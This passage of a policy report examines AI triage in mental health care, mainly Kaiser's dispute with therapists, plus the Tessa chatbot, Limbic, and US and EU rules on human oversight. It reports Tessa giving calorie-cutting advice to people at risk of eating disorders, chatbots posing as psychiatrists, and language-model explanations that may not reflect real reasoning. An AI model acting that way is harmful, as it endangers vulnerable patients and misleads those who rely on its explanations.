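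| Suicide risk in the e-visit | None of the 15 questions asks about self-harm | Kaiser fails to screen these patients for suicide risk | Every screen shows a number for reaching a live person, and the e-visit is "not the only path" to care |
| Clerks | Scripts ask about self-harm, depression and anxiety | Clerks carry out triage without a licence | Clerks only schedule appointments, do no triage or assessment, and have training in when to involve clinical staff |
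| Length of calls | No published call records | Calls last under three minutes, with a 2.5-minute target in Southern California | Calls have no time limit; Kaiser tracks the average to plan staffing |
| Jobs | A clinician's account of one team | Kaiser is replacing therapists with AI | The claim is false, and AI will not replace human assessment |

The two sides disagree more about what to call the clerks' screening than about what the clerks do. Kaiser told Anderson that the screening questions direct patients to "the most suitable and efficient type of appointment". If a caller's answer about self-harm determines whether they speak to a clinician now or wait ten business days, the script sorts patients by urgency, which is triage in the ordinary sense. The regulator will have to decide whether it is also triage under California law.

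The dispute over the e-visit is more about facts. Kaiser's public statements don't specify at what point a professional decides to send a patient to Meru Health instead of a Kaiser therapist.

### Patients sent to the wrong care

The most detailed example of harm in the complaints involves the phone script. A new patient called Kaiser about a week after attempting suicide by overdose. The clerk asked the question about the last five days, the patient answered no, and the clerk booked a routine appointment more than a week away. When the patient arrived, the therapist found that they had active suicidal thoughts and within minutes placed the patient on an involuntary psychiatric hold. The therapist reported the case to management in March 2025 on an unsafe-assignment form, which NUHW reproduces.

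The union blames both the unlicensed clerk and the script, but the script is easier to fault. A therapist who asked only the scripted question could have got the same answer, and a clerk who asked about any recent suicide attempt might have uncovered this one. A clinician's advantage is being free to ask questions outside the script, but a three-minute call leaves little time for them.

Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist in Oakland and member of the union's bargaining committee, usually sees patients about two weeks after triage. She told CalMatters that their symptoms had become significantly more severe by then because the new system had wrongly classified them as able to wait. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a chronic pain programme, told Romeo that patients she had referred for intense depression or delusions sometimes never got a call or ended up in group classes. Khalsa said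 she had seen the new system miss self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt.

These first-hand accounts come from people well placed to notice errors, but those people are on one side of a contract dispute. Romeo's article discloses that NUHW helps fund its publisher, Capital & Main. No patient records are available to check the accounts against.

The errors also create work. Khalsa takes almost two dozen triage calls on a typical day, up to a third of them with patients who have struggled to get the right care. At 10 to 15 minutes each, those calls would take between one and two hours of her day. Some of that time isn't extra, because these patients would have needed a triage call under the old system too. But they now reach her after a failed first attempt, and she and Marcucci-Morris both spend more time calming people down, which staff call "service recovery". Counting only the shorter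 first calls when calculating Kaiser's savings would leave out this extra time.

### The investigation and the contract talks

The Department of Managed Health Care has confirmed that it is investigating the July 2026 complaint, but it keeps the details confidential. It told CalMatters that no union had previously complained to it about a health plan's use of algorithms and AI in behavioural health care.

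Kaiser's record gives the regulator reason to take the complaint seriously. In February 2025, the department found that Kaiser had failed to show enough oversight to ensure that patients received proper suicide-risk screening, assessment and treatment. NUHW describes the finding as "this precise violation", but the passage it quotes is about Kaiser's quality assurance programme and doesn't mention the e-visit. In February 2026, Kaiser agreed with the US Department of Labor to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. Romeo reports that the Labor Department, in its announcement, said Kaiser had used questionnaire answers "to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". Kaiser says that matter did not involve AI.

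But Kaiser also had serious problems when therapists did the triage. State regulators fined it $4 million in 2014 over long waits between therapy appointments. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million to settle findings of serious delays that largely predated the e-visit. Long waits since the e-visit began can't be blamed on the new triage system without a comparison. Kaiser says it has spent more than $2 billion since 2020 to expand mental health care and now consistently meets the state's rules on timely access.

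The union's contract expired on 30 September 2025. One of the main disagreements is over a phrase stating that new technology "is not to replace but to assist" therapists. Kaiser accepted it in its 2025 contract with Southern California therapists but refuses it in Northern California, according to NUHW. In a KQED interview, Marcucci-Morris said managers had denied any intention to replace therapists but wouldn't put that in writing, because they couldn't predict the future and needed flexibility. Her account is consistent with Kaiser having no current plan to replace therapists but wanting to keep the option.

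The therapists held a one-day strike on 18 March 2026, and more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them. Not all of the therapists oppose the technology. Khalsa asked that clinicians stay involved in "determining the right level of care" (Michigan Public, *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, 2026).

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the dispute in July, but Kaiser declined to attend. On 1 September the board passed a resolution against three of Kaiser's contract proposals. According to KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health care* (2026), the proposals would allow it to outsource care, exclude therapists from clinical decision-making and refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. The resolution only urges Kaiser to withdraw them, but the city has some leverage as a customer. The city, its school district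 and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums last year, KQED reports.

Four days of mediation in August produced no agreement. At the start of September, the two sides had no further dates scheduled, according to *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

### Kaiser's AI agreement with other unions

Kaiser has reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents a different group of about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other Kaiser staff. Negotiators settled the wording in August 2025, and members ratified their new contracts by April 2026, after two work stoppages, including a five-week strike.

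The text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2026), gives workers three main things:

- A task force of five union and five management members, which hears about planned technology and makes recommendations on how to develop and introduce it.
- A bigger role for Kaiser's existing teams of front-line staff and managers, which can propose uses for AI. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of these teams.
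- Notice to the union before Kaiser introduces new AI to monitor productivity or performance.

The agreement also states that AI should complement clinical judgement, with human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate", but doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. It doesn't give the task force power to stop or delay a tool, or promise that AI won't replace staff. On jobs, it refers to older agreements, including one on employment and income security that Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions (2026) kept in force.

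Enforcement is weak and split between contracts. If Kaiser fails to give notice of a monitoring tool, a union can use only its local contract's dispute procedure, not the national one. OFNHP (2026), one of the Alliance unions, told members that many terms, such as wages and working conditions, had moved into local contracts, where members could file grievances over violations. Alliance-wide programmes stayed in a separate document, which probably includes the AI task force because it is also Alliance-wide. Even if a union won a grievance over the task force, it might only get a meeting.

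A similar task force might not have covered the e-visit. The existing one handles initiatives that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and the disputed triage system operates across Northern California. Either side can propose another large project, but the task force must agree to review it.

Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who observed the negotiations, are more positive in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. They call the result a "landmark agreement" because it gives workers a voice from identifying a problem through to training. That could matter in practice, since a triage therapist who saw the phone script before its launch might well have objected to the five-day question. But the researchers weren't detached observers, because Kochan had presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks began. They also report that the sides disagreed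 over how early workers should be involved, and that Kaiser still had to make sure the task force included executives who decide on technology spending.

Kaiser offered NUHW a comparable committee, with clinicians and union representatives, to give "input and recommendations" on AI in mental health care. Kaiser Permanente (2026) says NUHW rejected it outright. In August, Kaiser said in *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) that the offer was still open, and quoted the praise from Kochan and colleagues.

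NUHW could reasonably want both the committee and the phrase it is seeking, because they serve different purposes. A committee could improve a tool but couldn't protect a therapist's job. The phrase might help a therapist who was replaced by software file a grievance, although an arbitrator might not read it as a ban because it only states an intention.

### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

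In March 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association told its helpline staff, who had just voted to unionise, that it would close the helpline. A few paid staff and many volunteers ran the service. The association planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, but said the chatbot wasn't meant to replace the helpline.

Researchers had designed Tessa as a rule-based program with prewritten replies and tested it in a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. In May 2023, however, an activist named Sharon Maxwell published replies in which Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within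 days, before the helpline was due to close.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative AI feature after the trial, so the results applied to a version that users were no longer getting. Tessa was also a prevention programme tested on people at risk, while people who contact a helpline are already ill and sometimes in crisis. Either difference would have been a reason to keep the helpline open until someone had tested the new version on the people who would use it.

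Current models would probably handle Maxwell's questions better than Tessa, which is now more than three years old. But a supplier using a newer model can still change its product after a trial without telling the clinic that relies on the result.

### Rogers Behavioral Health

A more recent dispute involves Limbic, which makes the chatbot used in England's talking therapy services. Rogers Behavioral Health, an American provider with facilities in ten states, announced a partnership with Limbic in late 2024 and uses its software for intake. In August 2025 Limbic published a case study that presented the project as a success.

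Some staff disagree. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist in Madison, Wisconsin, told Romeo about a patient at very severe risk of suicide who needed inpatient care but was admitted to the least intensive programme in the building. Quinlan estimated that her classes, which usually have eight or more people, typically include at least one who shouldn't be there. Kate Zolandz, a former therapist at another site, said that screening for past aggression seemed to lapse after the site began using Limbic, and that the resulting crises put even more strain on staff. Limbic didn't respond to Romeo's requests for comment.

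Rogers says that only its licensed clinicians make admission, placement and treatment decisions. If so, a clinician approved the suicidal patient's placement. The clinician may have trusted an incomplete AI summary, as one would expect from the laboratory experiments, or made a mistake unrelated to Limbic. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened, and they don't include the number of patients Rogers misplaced before it used the software.

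Staff at the West Allis site voted 54 to 4 in April 2026 to join NUHW. Several told Romeo they wanted Rogers to be more open about how it uses AI. By August, Rogers had not agreed to negotiate.

Well-documented successes are harder to find among workplace disputes, partly because people don't file complaints about changes that go well. The best recent evidence of a good outcome in intake is still the trial of the PreA chatbot in two Chinese hospitals, but PreA added a step before the doctor's work and didn't replace anyone.

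### What these cases can't count

The cases above help identify how a system fails. The overdose case revealed a faulty question, the four e-visits revealed a missing question, and the Tessa case revealed an untested update. A single example is enough to justify fixing each of these problems.

Cases can't show how often such failures happen. They also can't show whether failures are more common than before, partly because NUHW had less reason to collect errors made by its own members. Suppose Kaiser's new system sorts 3,000 patients a week and wrongly tells 1% of them to wait. That would be 30 patients a week, or more than 1,500 a year, enough to give therapists plenty of alarming stories. But if the old triage clinicians had made the same mistake with 2% of patients, there would have been twice as many errors before the change. These rates are invented, and the true comparison could just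 as easily go the other way.

Kaiser's call centre nurses are in dispute with the company over software that monitors their calls. They can't say whether shorter calls harm patients, because they lose contact with patients when the call ends. A 2024 records request found no patient complaints to the regulator about Kaiser's call times, according to The Markup (2026). The lack of complaints doesn't prove much, because patients who get bad advice in a short call may not know that a longer one would have gone differently.

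Kaiser probably has the data to settle much of this. Its therapists assess patients at their first appointment, so it could compare the e-visit, clerks and triage clinicians by how often therapists find an urgent problem in patients each had judged able to wait. It would need to allow for differences between the patients who use each route, and to follow up those who never reached a therapist, including people the e-visit sent to an app. The regulator could ask for the same figures from the years before 2023, when therapists answered the phones.

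## Laws and guidance that require a human

California's health plan regulator will have to judge Kaiser's triage system under state laws that reserve certain decisions for health professionals. The most relevant are two sections of the Health and Safety Code, one on triage and one on the use of software to decide whether a health plan will pay for care.

### Triage in California

California's Section 1367.03 requires health plans to offer phone triage at all hours, with a wait of no more than 30 minutes. The version in the California Legislature's *California 2021 SB225 Chaptered* (2021) defines triage as assessing a person's symptoms "via communication with" a physician, registered nurse or other qualified health professional to determine how urgently they need care. The professional must be trained in triage and talk to the patient, so approving someone else's assessment afterwards wouldn't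 be enough.

Unlicensed staff may ask questions on a professional's behalf and pass the caller on. They may not "under any circumstances" use the answers to assess the caller's condition or determine when the caller needs to be seen. HPSJ, a Californian health plan, gave its providers the same instruction in *Provider Education*.

Kaiser's clerks seem to do what the section forbids when they use a caller's answers to decide whether the caller gets a visit within 48 hours or within ten business days. Kaiser could argue that its clerks only follow a script and make no decision themselves, but then any plan could avoid the rule by writing its triage decisions down in advance.

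The e-visit questionnaire is a harder case because the ban applies to an unlicensed "staff person" and doesn't mention software. Under the section's definition, triage always involves a professional, so a questionnaire without one could fall outside it. Kaiser would then be allowed to offer the questionnaire as long as patients can also reach a professional by phone. The National Union of Healthcare Workers argues that the e-visit is triage without the required professional. It says some patients wait two weeks for an assessment they should get by phone within 30 minutes, and those sent to apps or classes may never get one.

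The union also cites licensing laws that make assessment part of the practice of psychology and counselling. In addition, it cites a rule that health plans may use only certain multidimensional criteria to choose a level of mental health care. A depression score and an anxiety score probably wouldn't meet that standard, whether a person or a computer calculated them.

### Whether a questionnaire counts as utilisation review

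In 2024, California added rules on software to the section of law that governs utilisation review, a health plan's check on whether requested care is medically necessary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) gave as the reason that AI can reinforce human bias while making it look mathematically neutral. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

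Under subdivision (k) of California's *§ 1367.01*, software may not "supplant" health care providers' decision-making, or deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. This ban doesn't mention approvals, but the statute's next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. That person must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances.

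Whether this rule covers an intake questionnaire depends on what counts as a request. The whole section applies to plans that review "requests by providers", but when a patient fills in the e-visit, no provider has requested anything, so the reviewer would have no provider's recommendation to consider. In *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, the law firm Fenwick also reads the law as covering reviews of requests for covered services. Kaiser says its tool doesn't determine medical necessity.

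The union replies that members can't get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser, so a tool that offers one person a therapist and another an app determines what care they receive. The wording of subdivision (k) gives this argument some support, because it applies to reviews of "requests for covered health care services" and doesn't specify who must make the request. A patient who asked for therapy and got a stress class might argue that Kaiser's software had modified the request.

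Kaiser's argument is stronger here, because most of the section assumes that a provider has already recommended treatment. The union has a stronger case under the triage section. Kaiser is unusual, however, because it is both insurer and provider. Elsewhere, a therapist might assess the patient and an insurer might then review the therapist's request, but Kaiser's questionnaire could affect both steps at once. If the regulator accepts Kaiser's reading, the software rule will protect patients whose therapist has requested treatment but not those still trying to reach a therapist.

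### Illinois's limits on AI in therapy

Illinois took a different approach in August 2025, with a law that sorts the tasks of therapy by how much AI may do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* sets these limits for licensed professionals:

| Use of AI | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Scheduling, billing, messages about logistics | Allowed |
| Supplementary support | Therapy notes, trends in anonymised data, lists of outside services | Allowed, with written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
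| Therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans | A proposed course of treatment | Allowed only with the professional's review and approval |
| Therapeutic communication | Asking about feelings, offering reassurance or coping strategies | AI may not interact directly with clients |
| Independent therapeutic decisions; detecting emotions or mental states | No examples given | Banned |

The professional keeps "full responsibility" for everything the AI produces in its permitted uses. After a hearing, the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The Act doesn't define "review and approval", so it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the professional to form an opinion before reading the draft.

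A clinic in Illinois couldn't use Therabot as the Dartmouth researchers did, because staff in that study read its messages only after participants had received them. It is less clear whether the Act would allow the Swedish trial's AI-drafted feedback. A psychologist approved each draft, but the feedback was therapeutic communication, and the Act doesn't let professionals use AI in therapeutic communication.

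Illinois's ban on using AI to detect mental states could also restrict tools that help keep patients safe. Both Therabot and the student chatbot Kai relied on software to spot signs of suicidal thoughts or acute distress. Illinois allows AI to draft a treatment plan if a professional approves it, but makes no such exception for detecting mental states. A therapist might therefore break the law by using AI alerts for suicide risk, even after checking each one. The state could remove the doubt by explicitly allowing such alerts.

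The Act's definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians, so the limits in the table don't bind psychiatrists. The Act also exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A company might try to use that exemption by calling its chatbot a wellness tool, even though users could tell it about the same problems they would take to a therapist.

The state's professional regulator, IDFPR, in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), presented the law as a way to protect both patients and the jobs of behavioural health providers. The law protects those jobs more than Kaiser's agreement with the Alliance unions does, because clinics can't legally use software for the therapeutic conversation.

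### Other states and enforcement in 2026

Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI as a therapist or doctor, or offering one programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care. Tennessee bans only advertising or representing an AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they aren't human, and companies may not sell what users type.

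Lists of these laws differ because "ban" has no settled meaning. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine.

A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing conversation. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the twelve laws share several themes, including crisis protocols and bans on misrepresenting a chatbot as a licensed service. Referring a suicidal user to a crisis line could help, but it doesn't mean that a clinician reviews the conversation.

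California nearly adopted rules like those in Illinois. Its bill would have barred companion chatbots from providing therapy and required professional review of AI-generated treatment plans, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. The Senate gave the bill final approval 40–0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

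The most prominent enforcement has relied on older laws. Pennsylvania sued over Character.AI's "psychiatrist" chatbots, alleging that they practised medicine without a licence (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). In October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case. The states' investigation had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Neither case tests what counts as adequate review, because no clinician was reviewing these chatbots' conversations.

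### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, such as mammography software, and systems for triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

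The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

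The Act doesn't make clear whether a screening programme could let AI alone read low-risk mammograms, as the Spanish AITIC researchers proposed. Hovda and colleagues think programmes can currently replace at most one of the two human readers, given European guidelines on double reading and their interpretation of the Act. But they add that "overseen" still needs to be defined, and that the Act might in future allow AI-only reading of low-risk mammograms.

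Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, but not that they approve each result. Legislators did require a check on every case for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 contains no similar requirement for medical images.

A regulator could still object that overseers must be able to reverse the output "in any particular situation", which they cannot do in practice if nobody looks at the image. A programme would have a better case if radiologists read a random sample of cleared mammograms, tracked interval cancers and could restore human reading at once. It would also have to comply with data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

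### The US device regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To be exempt, the software must work with medical information but not analyse images, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

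Mammography software can't qualify, because it analyses images, and neither can a chatbot that gives treatment advice directly to patients. A tool that takes a patient's history and then suggests diagnoses to a doctor might qualify if the doctor can see the evidence behind each suggestion. This is hard to establish with a language model, because the explanation it writes may not reflect how it reached the answer.

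In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Now it generally won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, so software can qualify even if busy clinicians rarely do. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that it matters whether clinicians actually do this review.

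The FDA was still deciding how to regulate generative AI devices for mental health when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025, and it had not yet authorised any. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a clinician prescribes to adults with depression, and how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription. The committee only advises the FDA, so its discussion created no requirement for human review. Apps marketed only for general wellness can often avoid device regulation, much as they might avoid Illinois's law.

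### What the rules leave out

A check is more likely to catch errors if the reviewer has enough time, judges the case independently and can overrule the software, and if someone measures how many errors the reviewer catches. The main rules cover these conditions unevenly:

| Rule | Time to review | Independent judgement | Authority to overrule | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, triage | No minimum | Professional assesses the patient directly | Professional decides | Not required |
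| California, utilisation review | Deadlines, but no minimum | Professional must consider the patient's history, but may see the software's answer first | Professional decides | Periodic review of the software, not explicitly of the reviewer |
| Illinois, treatment plans | No minimum | Not required | Professional can refuse approval | Not required |
| EU, high-risk systems | "Necessary support", but no minimum | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Overseers must be able to reverse the output | Not required for overseers |

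Authority to overrule the AI is the condition that the rules cover best and the easiest to write into law, but it does little good if the reviewer doesn't notice the error. Article 14 emphasises awareness of automation bias, though that may not help much, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice.

None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for review. California requires utilisation review decisions within five business days in ordinary cases and 72 hours in urgent ones. These limits protect patients from delay, but an understaffed plan could meet them by having its reviewers spend less time on each case.

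As an invented example, suppose two Illinois clinics each have 200 AI-drafted treatment plans a week, 4 of them with a serious error. A therapist at the first clinic spends five minutes on each plan, almost 17 hours in total, and catches 3 errors. A therapist at the second spends 20 seconds on each, just over an hour in total, and catches 1. Both clinics could say that a licensed professional had reviewed and approved every plan, and the second would have much lower costs.

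### The case for simple rules and the case against

Simple rules are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a licensed person approved a decision, and the union could use timestamps on four e-visits to argue that nobody had. Proving that a reviewer catches too few errors would take far more cases, and the company would probably dispute what counts as an error. In England, NICE sets a similarly simple condition that a clinician must still assess every patient who uses a digital front door.

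These rules also make someone responsible for the result. A patient harmed by a bad treatment plan in Illinois can identify the professional who approved it, and that professional can't blame the software. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote California's vetoed bill, said AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself".

But the person who signs may have little control over the workload. If a clinic gives a therapist 20 seconds to review each plan, the therapist bears "full responsibility" for a process that managers designed. Green warned about this shift in blame, and about rules that make flawed tools look acceptable.

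Strict rules also reduce access to care. Illinois's ban on therapeutic conversations applies to a clinic's chatbot even if it performs well in trials. Some patients who would have used it will wait for a therapist, and others will turn to a general chatbot that no clinician monitors. The ban may still be right for products that nobody has tested on people in crisis, but the Act has no procedure for lifting it when the evidence improves.

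A regulator could keep the simple rule and also test the reviewer. If each of the two clinics in the example planted five faulty plans a week, then at the same catch rates the careful therapist would catch about 38 of 50 after ten weeks and the hurried one about 12, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The tests would add only 2.5% to the therapists' work, but the clinics would have to remove the planted plans before they reached patients.

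California may not need a new law to start measuring human oversight in utilisation review. Section 1367.01 already requires health plans to review their software's "performance, use, and outcomes" periodically and to open the software to inspection. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), guidance on a parallel law for health insurers, repeats both duties but doesn't specify what to measure. Regulators could ask how often reviewers overrule the software, how long they spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch.
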